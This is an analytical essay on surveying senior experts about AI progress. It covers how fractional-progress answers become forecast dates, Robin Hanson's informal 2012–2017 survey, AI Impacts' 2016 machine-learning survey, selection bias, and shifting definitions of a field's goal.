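# Surveying senior experts about progress in their fields: question design, selection bias and moving baselines

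## How an estimate of progress is asked for and turned into a date

Expert surveys are a common way to judge how fast a research field is moving and when it may reach some goal. Most surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) ask for a date, or for the probability that machines will do some kind of work by a given year. A few instead ask experienced researchers a *fractional-progress question*, which is what percentage of the distance from a past state of their field to a stated goal the field has covered so far. The goal is usually human-level performance, meaning that machines do the field's tasks about as well as people do. Simple arithmetic then turns the percentage into a forecast.

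In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post from August 2012, the economist Robin Hanson proposed putting this question to senior experts across AI, and he collected answers himself until 2017. The survey takes little effort to run, and the question takes a minute to answer. Whether the resulting dates can be trusted at all depends on the arithmetic, who answers, and what the respondents take the field and its goal to be.

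### From a percentage to a date

Vera, an invented respondent, began working on household robots in 1995 and receives the question in 2015. In the wording that the research group AI Impacts used in a 2016 survey, she considers three points: where her area was when she started (A), where it is now (B), and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there (C). Her answer is the distance from A to B as a fraction of the distance from A to C. She thinks of twenty chores. In this invented history, robots could do none of them in 1995 and can do four as well as a person by 2015, so she answers 20%.

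Call the whole distance D, the fraction covered f, and the years elapsed t. The field has covered fD in t years, so its average speed is fD/t. The distance still to go is (1 − f)D. Dividing the distance by the speed gives

remaining time = (1 − f)D ÷ (fD/t) = t(1 − f)/f.

For Vera that is 20 × 0.8/0.2, or 80 years, which puts human-level household robots in 2095. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gets the same figure by dividing the years already spent by the fraction of progress made, which gives the total time, and then subtracting the years already spent.

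Because D has dropped out of the formula, experts can answer without saying what unit the distance is measured in, but the choice of unit still affects their answers. Vera counted chores, which gives vacuuming a floor the same weight as dressing a toddler. A colleague who weighted the chores by difficulty might look at the same robots and answer 3%. The formula gives a sound date only on a scale where equal shares of the distance take equal amounts of time, and Vera had no particular reason to use such a scale.

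Small answers make matters worse. Here is the remaining time for a range of answers, all covering twenty years:

| Fraction covered in 20 years | Years remaining | Date, if asked in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 3995 |
| 5% | 380 | 2395 |
| 10% | 180 | 2195 |
| 20% | 80 | 2095 |

Lowering an answer from 20% to 19% adds about five years to the forecast, while lowering it from 5% to 4% adds a hundred. People like round numbers, and the forecasts for 5% and 10% are two centuries apart. An answer of "less than 1%" shows only that the forecast date is later than 3995.

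Because of the same curvature, the combined estimate depends on whether one averages the fractions or the waiting times. If one person answers 1% and another 20%, the average fraction is 10.5%, which implies a wait of about 170 years, but the average of their two waiting times is 1,030 years. Medians, which AI Impacts reports, largely avoid this problem because converting fractions into years reverses the order of the answers and leaves the middle one in the middle. Answers of 100% or more leave no remaining time to compute, and AI Impacts excluded them from its calculation for the 2016 survey.

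AI Impacts states two assumptions that the method needs to get from there to a date for AI as a whole. The first, *linear extrapolation*, is that progress continues at the average rate people have observed so far. If robots had learned one of Vera's four chores in the first decade and three in the second, the sixteen remaining chores would take 80 years at the average pace but 53 at the pace of the second decade, and less if the pace kept rising. The second assumption is that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts concedes that this could be wrong in either direction, because a handful of subfields might be enough, or some of the necessary ones might not exist yet.

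### Why ask about the past at all

Research on planning gives a reason not to ask Vera for a date, although doing so would be simpler. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have: singular information, about the case at hand, and distributional information, about how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, in which scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite plenty of experience with late projects.

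Planners underestimate how long projects will take partly because they consider possible mishaps one at a time. Builders finish on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, so none seems worrying by itself, but with ten independent mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky recommended an "external approach", in which planners base the estimate on how long similar projects usually take instead of listing mishaps.

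*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later described the same contrast using the names most people now know, the *inside view* and the *outside view*. It traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which people anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Its best-known example, reprinted in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's planning anecdote*, is a team that set out in 1976 to write a school curriculum on decision-making. After a year, the members each wrote down how much longer they needed, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

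Hanson called his own arithmetic an "outside view calculation", and the label has some merit. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that the form of a question can affect which kind of information an expert uses. An expert asked what a new product will cost adds up the components, while one asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget thinks of past overruns. Similarly, a fractional-progress question makes Vera look back over twenty years of robots, whereas a question about dates would have led her to imagine the breakthroughs to come.

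The label is still too strong. The curriculum expert could consult a set of finished projects, whereas Vera has only one field, and it is unfinished. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem, with little or no distributional information, and added that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that the phrase originally meant forecasting from a class of similar cases but now also covers trend extrapolation, deference to surveys and much else, all of which benefit from a reputation that only the original technique earned. He doesn't object to trend extrapolation, which is the method Hanson uses, but he wants people to call it that.

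The method is also only partly an outside view. Vera watched the field move from A to B, but nobody has yet gone from B to C, so she has to estimate that distance from how hard the unsolved problems seem to her. That is the kind of inside-view judgement the method was meant to avoid, and her 20% depends on it because the denominator is the whole distance from A to C.

### Who ends up answering

Even if every respondent judged perfectly, selection could make the survey misleading. Selection happens through the choice of fields and experts, each expert's decision to reply, and the number of years a person must have stayed in a field to count as senior.

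Fields progress at different speeds, so the choice of fields strongly affects a survey's results. AI Impacts points out that Hanson heard from people in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, two areas that nobody named in its own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Two surveys can therefore produce very different estimates even if their respondents agree about every field. Requiring respondents to have twenty years' experience in their field also excludes every field less than twenty years old, however fast it is progressing.

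A surveyor might recruit experts from the speakers at a workshop, the authors at a large conference or their own acquaintances. These are different populations, and success probably affects who gets invited to speak. Some of the people asked will not reply, and *non-response bias* is the error that arises when their views differ from those of the people who do. Suppose that 100 roboticists are asked and 20 answer, giving an average estimate of 20%, while the other 80 would have said 5%. The average for the full group is 8%, which implies a wait of 230 years, but the survey implies 80.

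Surveys of senior experts also select for people who stayed in their field. Vera is in the sample because she still works on household robots. Colleagues who quit in 2003 because nothing worked are missing, which raises the average answer, but so are those who solved their part of the problem and moved on, which lowers it. The remaining answers don't show which effect is larger. The selection is also severe, since only eight of the 107 answers that AI Impacts used from its 2016 survey came from people with at least twenty years in their area.

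### Baselines that move

The *baseline* is the starting state and the definition of the goal against which a respondent measures progress. It moves when people change their minds about what counts as the field, where it began or what it is for between the start of the period and the judgement. It can move in two directions, and Vera's chores show roughly how large the effect is. The robots are the same in each row below.

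| What Vera counts in 2015 | Done | Not done | Fraction | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty chores she had in mind in 1995 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 80 |
| Only the eight chores that robots proved suited to | 4 | 4 | 50% | 20 |
| The twenty, minus three solved ones that now seem "mere mechanics" | 1 | 16 | 6% | 320 |

The middle row is inflation. Researchers drift towards problems on which their methods work, the field comes to mean those problems, and the abandoned ones disappear from the denominator. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, described a case from language research. Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis of 1974 was about how a machine might use knowledge and inference to understand children's stories. His 1993 book was about extracting statistical patterns from large collections of text, which Davis considered valuable,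 rigorous and "much narrower". A language researcher in 1993 who scored the field on statistical patterns could report a great deal of progress. One who scored it on understanding stories could report very little. (Davis expected the thesis to prove the more influential work in the long run. The language models that now discuss stories with their users came out of the statistical line, so a narrowed field can still be on the road to its old goal.)

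The bottom row is deflation, known in AI as the *AI effect*. Once a machine can do a task, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. Chess is the standard example. In a 1979 passage that Davis quotes, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in a New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

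Hofstadter had a theory about what chess demands and revised it when it failed, which is not necessarily cheating. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), written after the machine had beaten Kasparov over a full match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, because it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument, popular at the time, that it did not count because it only searched "blindly" through millions of moves. Any real explanation of intelligence, he replied, will build it from small steps that are not themselves intelligent. His point matters for surveys of progress because if a task drops off the list as soon as somebody can explain how a machine does it, the fraction covered can never approach 100%, whatever machines do.

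Both sorts of revision followed the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, in November 2026. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reports in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that within a week a fellow researcher told him AI still lacked real creativity, since no AI had come up with a question as prestigious by itself. Häggström answers that a question takes years to acquire such prestige, and that AI had been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede offer a more considered revision in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want "proof" to mean an argument that people can share and understand, because a proof has traditionally let mathematicians check a result for themselves. That may well be a good definition, but someone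 who adopts it after the event is measuring progress towards a different goal from the one a mathematician would have written down in 2006.

Some experimental evidence suggests that news of AI shifts people's standards. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Lee Simmons, 2023) describes studies by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. In one, about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential each of twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to attributes that machines seemed to lack, such as personality and morality. The researchers had expected them to give lower ratings to logic and other abilities that machines share, but they did not. So people appear to add weight to what AI has not achieved more than they discount what it has, though either change lowers the fraction of the goal achieved. The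 participants were rating human nature, not progress in a research field, so how far the result applies to senior AI researchers is a guess.

Hanson saw the danger of inflation about a year into his survey. He wrote that, looking backward, one can always define areas that have made great progress, so he asked people to judge each field "as it was conceived twenty years ago". He was asking them to use a *frozen definition*, which fixes the field and its goal at a stated date and keeps them unchanged for later judgements. This would also guard against the AI effect if respondents held to it. But nobody wrote down Vera's twenty chores in 1995. She lists them from memory in 2015, and people tend to remember their earlier views as closer to their present ones than they were.

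## Robin Hanson's survey of senior AI researchers, 2012 to 2017

Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In 1991 he presented a paper on probability at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, and someone in the audience asked how it could be AI, since it used maths. Specialists in probability had set up their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), to have somewhere to publish. By the time Hanson presented a paper there in the summer of 2012, maths was an accepted part of AI. As he listened to the other talks, he tried to work out how far the field had come in the 21 years since his IJCAI talk.

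Hanson was most impressed by a demonstration of a system that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing something important in the video, which he thought was pretty good for such a hard problem. He guessed that AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities in twenty years, at least in the areas related to probability, which he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. He added that progress could even be said to have slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. The length of the period matters because the twenty years before 2012 began four years after Pearl's book. Asking about thirty years would have given a higher average speed and an earlier forecast.

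Hanson put the question to a few other people at UAI who had been in the field for twenty years, and they roughly agreed with him. For the next five years he asked experts in other areas when he met them, and added their answers to the bottom of his blog post.

### The answers

Years in the table are those in which Hanson added the answer. A dash means that he recorded nothing about the pace.

| Year | Respondent | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
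|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others at UAI | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | No acceleration |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | No acceleration |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | No acceleration |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level 20 years ago | – |
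| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Speeding up |
| 2014 | Peter Norvig | Language and search | No figure | – |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | About 5% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slowing down |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
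| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – |

Most answers fall between 5% and 10%, and Hanson's guess at UAI looks fairly typical. But the experts disagree in the three areas that appear more than once. Cardie's 20% for language implies a wait of 80 years. Kautz gave 10% three years later, after what he considered a noticeable acceleration, which implies 180 years. In robotics, Legault's 5% implies 380 years, and Dollar's answer for grasping implies more than 1,980. Grasping is only one part of robotics and may be an unusually hard one, although a reader commenting on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought 1% implausibly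 low even for grasping.

The answers differ most on constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that breaks none of a set of rules, as when a school draws up a timetable. Faltings and Kautz both said that machines had already been at or above human level twenty years earlier, which would leave no fraction of the distance to report. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said that her field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. Even at a steady pace, the rest would take another 180 years. Perhaps she was thinking of everything people do when they reason about constraints, including working out what the constraints are, while the other two were thinking of solving a problem that somebody had already written down. Hanson's notes are too short to settle it. But if two such similar descriptions of a field can produce such different answers, the definition of the field may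 affect the estimates more than the experts' knowledge of its progress.

### Whether progress was speeding up

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, last revised in 2020) states in its summary that only one respondent observed acceleration, in the slowest-moving subfield. The table below the summary marks four: Dollar, Kelley, Kautz (on language) and Legault. The summary seems to be out of date. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, published in January 2015, also gives a count of one, out of six respondents who commented on the pace, which was correct for the list at the time. Three more respondents reported acceleration afterwards, and Husfeldt's field has since replaced Dollar's as the slowest. AI Impacts' later page on fractional progress counts four answers of faster progress, three of no change, two of slower progress and six blanks.

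Peter McCluskey complained in *AGI Timelines* (2016), on his blog Bayesian Investor, that Hanson played down this disagreement. The experts Hanson relied on had no consensus even about whether progress was steady, accelerating or decelerating. But much of the disagreement disappears when the answers are sorted by date. Up to January 2015, only Dollar saw acceleration. After that, all three experts who mentioned the pace saw acceleration, and they placed it within the previous five years. Three answers from three different fields are not much evidence, but they are what we would expect if AI had sped up from about 2011.

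That would change the forecast considerably. If half of Kautz's 10% came in the last five of his twenty years, language research would have been covering 1% of the distance per year by 2016, twice its average rate. At that pace, the remaining 90% would take 90 years instead of 180.

### A field as it was conceived twenty years ago

On 4 October 2013, Hanson clarified that people should judge a field by its old definition, so that nobody could pick out the areas that had done well. The same update included the answers from Hall, Cardie and Faltings.

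Norvig's reply the following year illustrates what worried him. Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He said machines were far better than people at finding all the documents relevant to a query, and did pretty well at leaving out irrelevant ones, but still had far to go on deeper question answering. An expert in 2014 could have reported almost any fraction, depending on which of these tasks they treated as "the field".

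His reply also doesn't fit the question well, because "usable" is a lower standard than human level. People will use translations that a human translator would not accept as their own work. He told Hanson that he agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and AI Impacts lists him that way, but it gives him a separate row with no number and a note that his reply is hard to fit into the framework.

Several other respondents also didn't follow the clarification, or couldn't have. Meese studies how people process what they see. Human-level performance is not a goal for that science, because its subjects already perform at that level, so his 5% presumably measures how much of human vision researchers have explained. Boden, who wrote a well-known 1977 book on AI, gave 5% without specifying a subfield, so a rule about how to define subfields doesn't clarify her answer. Kelley's field was big data analysis,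 which few people in 1995 would have recognised as a field.

It is also unclear how many respondents heard the clarification. The UAI group, Mitchell and Shanahan had answered before Hanson published it, and AI Impacts suspects that his wording varied because he ran the poll informally over several years. Even if he had used it consistently, the starting definition would have depended on when he asked, with a 1992 definition for Mitchell and a 1997 definition for Husfeldt.

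Bayesian Investor makes a more basic objection, that the old definitions can preserve mistakes. McCluskey agrees that some changes in what AI researchers work on are fads, but others reflect what researchers have learned, and he expected many of the subfields of twenty years earlier to be dead ends. Slow progress in a subfield does delay AI if the subfield is a task that AI has to do, such as understanding speech. But if it is a strategy for building intelligence, one good strategy can make the rest obsolete, so the median strategy tells us little. His example was genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating evolution and which by 2016 looked fairly obsolete compared with neural networks. Hanson's list includes both tasks, such as grasping, and subfields closer to strategies, such as knowledge representation. A machine might one day do everything people do without anyone having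 made much progress on knowledge representation.

### The people he asked

Hanson asked people he happened to meet. He found Mitchell at the Singularity Summit, Shanahan at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can), and Hall, Cardie and Faltings at a workshop on social computing. He asked Dollar at a private event, Meese at a closed workshop, and Rossi and Boden at a closed meeting. Norvig had come to hear Hanson give a talk. Hanson gives no setting for the last four people on the list, and he doesn't record how many people he asked without getting an answer. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed AI forecasts in a document it updated several times in 2016. The review gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of respondents not chosen by an objective criterion.

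Hanson had also published his own answer of 5–10%, which was online from August 2012, and he was asking in person. Of the twelve percentages he collected from named people, eight are 5% or 10%, the two ends of his range. This looks suspicious, but 5 and 10 are also the numbers most people choose when they mean "a little", and Hall, Cardie, Dollar and Husfeldt all gave him quite different figures. We don't know whether the others knew his figure or whether it influenced them.

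Hanson's one firm rule was that respondents needed at least twenty years in their field. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people with long experience have seen many problems and techniques, so when a program like AlphaGo beats the best players of the board game Go, they can list the simplifying assumptions that made the task easier. Newcomers, he said, are more tempted to think that human-level AI is close.

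Hanson also argued from psychology that people who think about something in the abstract tend to trust simple theories and neglect messy details. He thought this happens when a survey asks for the date of human-level AI, and noted that respondents give much later dates, perhaps twice as far away, when asked when most people will lose their jobs. By contrast, someone who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years is very aware of the ones that nobody has solved.

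I think this is a better reason to distrust the dates than to trust the percentages. A researcher who knows each obstacle in her field will tend to assume that the field must remove them one by one, and may miss a general method that gets around many of them at once. Hanson accepted part of this, saying in the interview that past experience is relevant only while the field stays in a "similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

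Hanson expected it to stay there because, he argued, most innovation comes from many small improvements and little from big jumps. A reader of Overcoming Bias had noticed that the survey depends on this view. If AI needs a great many insights of roughly equal difficulty, it makes sense to call a field 10% finished. If it needs a handful of fundamental laws, progress is much harder to estimate, because a field might be one discovery away from most of its goal.

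### Centuries

In the original post, Hanson concluded that if his estimate was typical, "we probably have at least a century to go", and perhaps a great many centuries, at current rates of progress. This was more cautious than his arithmetic, which gives 180 to 380 years. He wrote this before any of the named respondents had answered, and their answers gave him no reason to change it.

Hanson relied more on the survey in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. He expected ems in about a century, so his scenario depended on ordinary AI taking longer than that. He divided twenty years by the experts' estimate of 5–10% progress in that time, and concluded that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reports only the slower end,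 at least 400 years.

Alexander objected that Hanson was setting aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers, most of whom expected human-level AI within fifty years, in favour of informal conversations. He also thought Hanson was much less demanding about ems, for which Hanson cited a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked a single neuroscientist. This complaint seems fair to me, though it is about consistency and would apply even if Hanson's survey were right. McCluskey replied on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that Hanson chose informal conversations to get an outside view from the experts. But he also thought it was wrong to choose between the two kinds of survey, since good forecasters use both. Even granting Hanson's assumptions about ems, he gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing of AI.

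Alexander also objected that progress should speed up as the economy grows and more money goes into AI research. Other critics have made a similar argument about computing power. Hanson's answer in the book was that extra research funding usually buys much less than a proportionate increase in progress. Alexander looked up the paper Hanson cited and found it was about government research on crops. McCluskey pointed out that elsewhere in the book Hanson cites a study of research spending of all kinds in thirty countries. Neither source is about AI, and even with diminishing returns, progress would speed up if funding grew fast enough.

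### Where the 372 years come from

The number that people now quote from the survey is not Hanson's. AI Impacts worked out a waiting time for each answer, counted from 2020, and reported a median of 372 years, which puts human-level AI in 2392. For an answer of 5% given in 2012, the steps are:

- 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years for the whole distance
- 400 − 20 = 380 years left in 2012
- 380 − 8 = 372 years left in 2020

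This is exactly Mitchell's answer. Her answer is also the median if we leave out Norvig's row, convert the other fifteen rows of the table into years, and count the two "already past human level" answers as the shortest. The exact length of the longest waits hardly affects a median, so Husfeldt could have said 0.5% or 0.005% without changing the result.

The median is much more sensitive to who is on the list. The five people who answered 5% have waits of 372 to 376 years, and the three who answered 10% have waits of 172 to 176. Only the UAI group lies between these clusters, at about 239 years if we read 5–10% as 7.5%. Norvig gave his views in a conversation after a talk. If we give him two rows, as Kautz has, and enter him as agreeing with Cardie on language and with Faltings on constraint satisfaction, the UAI group's row becomes the middle one and the median falls from 372 years to 239.

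### What Hanson has said since

Hanson's later forecasts are somewhat shorter than his survey implies. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. Counting from 2012, that date corresponds to a survey answer of about 13%, higher than any he received except Cardie's and those for constraint satisfaction. He did not mention the survey. He argued that impressive demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that he had already been misled by them once, in 1983, when he left graduate school in physics to work on AI. He also pointed out that the world still spent very little on AI compared with human workers.

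In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected a transition to much faster economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries", most likely because of AI. The notes to his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution have a heading about achieving full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, although that wording is the show's.

Hanson returned to the survey in February 2020, when AI Impacts compared it with a larger one from 2016 that had a median wait of 36 years. He replied by email that he had limited his sample to people with at least twenty years in their field, and asked whether AI Impacts could limit its sample in the same way.

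## The same question put to machine-learning researchers in 2016

As Hanson had asked, AI Impacts looked only at people who had spent at least twenty years in their area, and the median wait in the larger survey rose from 36 years to 142. That accounts for part of the disagreement with Hanson's 372 years, but it doesn't explain why researchers with less than ten years' experience gave answers that implied a wait of only 24 years. They had published at the same conferences as the veterans and answered the same question in the same two months.

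### The wording

The larger survey was the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes its first run, in May and June 2016. The researchers contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, and 111 answered the one about fractional progress.

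Respondents first named the AI research area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent in it. They then answered the three-point question that Vera received, giving the distance from A (the area when they started) to B (the area now) as a percentage of the distance from A to C. The survey described C as "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

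This fixes some of the weaknesses of Hanson's conversations, because everybody read the same words and nobody had to answer in front of the person who had proposed 5–10%. But the period now depends on the respondent. Hanson asked everyone about twenty years, while the median career among the ESPAI respondents was six years. The new wording has an advantage, since people probably remember the state of a field when they joined it better than its state in a year somebody else picked. However, the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how long each respondent has worked in the field. An answer of 10% from someone who started three years ago implies progress ten times as fast as the same answer from someone who started thirty years ago.

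The wording also doesn't fix the definition of the area. Hanson wanted people to judge a field as it was conceived twenty years earlier, but point C refers to the tasks "studied in this area", which most readers would take to mean the tasks studied now. A vision researcher who joined in 1996 hoping to build a machine that understands what is going on in a room could reasonably answer in 2016 about labelling photographs. Her starting point would then change too, to how well machines labelled photographs in 1996.

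For some areas it is hard to see what human level would be. The areas that people named, as listed by AI Impacts, include speech recognition and robotics, where one can at least compare a machine with a person. They also include manifold learning, Bayesian learning and graphical models, which are techniques. (AI Impacts counts 42 areas, but the list it calls complete has only 24 different names, so someone may have swapped the digits.) In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal paper on the later surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede that machines might automate everything while most such areas were still far from human level. McCluskey had made the same argument against Hanson's survey.

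AI Impacts tested its questions by having trial respondents talk aloud while taking the survey, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. This is a good way to find out that two people understand a question differently, but it doesn't give later respondents a definition of "computer vision".

### Thirty-six years, and who is in it

AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers. It converted them into waiting times with the usual formula, counting from 2020 as it did for Hanson's survey.

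| Time in the area | People | Median wait from 2020 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 20 years or more (included in the row above) | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |

The overall median mostly reflects the answers of newcomers, who make up almost two-thirds of the sample and were probably over-represented in it. Grace and colleagues looked up a random sample of the researchers who had not responded and found that they averaged 11.1 years in the field, against 8.6 for those who had. The difference matters here because more experienced respondents gave answers that implied a longer wait, though Grace and colleagues describe it as small and it may not matter for most of their questions. A survey that had reached everyone at the two conferences would probably have produced a later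 date.

AI Impacts also compared people who named all of machine learning or deep learning as their area with those who named something narrower. The median answer was 32 years in the broad group and 44 in the narrow one. AI Impacts found this odd, since one would expect machine learning as a whole to reach human level no sooner than its parts. It also reports 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, although the calculation includes only 107 people. Double counting doesn't seem to be the reason, because the four answers of more than a thousand years are split between the groups, three broad and one narrow, with none counted twice. Sixty-nine is also the number of people with under ten years' experience, so it may have been copied from that comparison by mistake. In that case there were 37 broad answers. The twelve-year difference isn't worth explaining in detail until someone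 recounts the groups.

### The four people whose fields had arrived

AI Impacts left out the four answers of 100% or more, which hardly affected the 2016 result. The median of the remaining 107 waits is the 54th shortest. Adding the four back with a wait of zero would move the median to what was previously the 52nd shortest, which is probably a year or two shorter. AI Impacts apparently kept such answers for Hanson's survey, since leaving out the two experts who thought constraint satisfaction had already passed human level would give 374 years instead of 372.

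The rule would distort the results more in a survey where many fields had already reached human level. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents say their area is at human level, and the other 60 expect waits of one year, two years and so on up to 60. The median wait for all 100 is 10.5 years, but dropping the 40 raises it to 30.5. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because the rule excludes each area once it reaches human level, so only the areas with longer waits remain in the sample.

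It also conflicts with AI Impacts' own assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median area reaches human level. If 60 of the 100 areas had reached it, human-level AI would already exist under that assumption, but the calculation would still give a future date based on the remaining 40.

### Two honest respondents

In the simplest explanation of the seniority gap, nobody has to be wrong. Suppose progress in some area doubles every five years and has reached 25% of the goal, so it will reach 50% in five years and 100% in ten. Omar joined the area five years ago and Ruth twenty years ago. They agree about all of its history, and each answers the ESPAI question correctly.

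| | Level when they joined | Level now | Share of the distance covered since | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar, 5 years | 12.5% | 25% | 12.5 of 87.5 points, or 14% | 30 years |
| Ruth, 20 years | 1.6% | 25% | 23.4 of 98.4 points, or 24% | 64 years |

Both have 75 points to go. Omar has seen an average gain of 2.5 points a year, so he forecasts another 30 years. Ruth's average is about 1.2 points a year because it includes the slow years before Omar arrived, so she forecasts another 64. Ruth knows more about the area and reports more progress than Omar does, but her forecast is less accurate.

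Both forecasts are too long because they assume straight-line progress and leave out the doubling. Even if the area stopped accelerating and kept its present speed of about 3.5 points a year, it would arrive in 22 years. Ruth would be right only if the recent burst ended and the area fell back to its twenty-year average. AI Impacts mentions that acceleration may continue, which would make everyone's implied date too late, and that the recent pace may be unrepresentative, in which case the veterans' longer waits may be the better guide.

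Grace and colleagues found that 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while 10% chose the first half (a table in the same paper gives 65% and 11%). For someone with a six-year career, the question compares 2010–2013 with 2013–2016, so most of these answers are about the years in which deep learning spread through the field. Respondents said only which half was faster, not how much faster. If Ruth had also been able to say that her second decade brought four times as much progress as her first, one could have worked out the doubling time and corrected her forecast.

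### How much acceleration can explain

Unless the field went backwards before Omar arrived, Ruth's wait can be at most four times his, however much progress has accelerated. Her period contains his, so she must report at least as large a fraction as he does. If they reported the same fraction, her wait would be four times his, because she has been there four times as long. That would happen only if the field made no progress in the fifteen years before Omar joined. With progress doubling every five years, the ratio is only 2.1.

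The ratio in the survey was much larger, at 5.2. Counted from 2016, the median wait was 146 years for people with at least twenty years in their area and 28 years for people with less than ten. How close this ratio comes to the limit depends on how long people in each group had worked, which AI Impacts does not report. But some plausible guesses at those lengths give a surprisingly simple picture. Suppose everyone had answered 13%, whatever their experience.

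| Group | Typical years in the area | Wait from 2016 if everyone answers 13% | Median wait in the survey, from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 4 (guess) | 27 | 28 |
| Everyone | 6 (median career in the survey) | 40 | 40 |
| 10 years or more | 13 (guess) | 87 | 90 |
| 20 years or more | 22 (guess) | 147 | 146 |

The years in the formula can produce the seniority gap even if senior and junior researchers gave the same percentages. The close match doesn't show what individuals said, because the guesses were chosen to fit.

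Such answers could arise if almost all the progress of two decades had come in the last four or five years. Some deep-learning researchers might have agreed with that in 2016, and in image recognition they would have had good reason to. It is harder to believe of two dozen areas that include optimization and learning theory. The other possibility is that people don't adjust their answers much for the length of the period. A researcher who thinks that her area has made some progress and has a long way to go may write 10% or 15% whether she started in 1996 or in 2012. If so, neither group's result is really a forecast, because the calculation turns the same vague impression into a short wait for newcomers and a long one for veterans.

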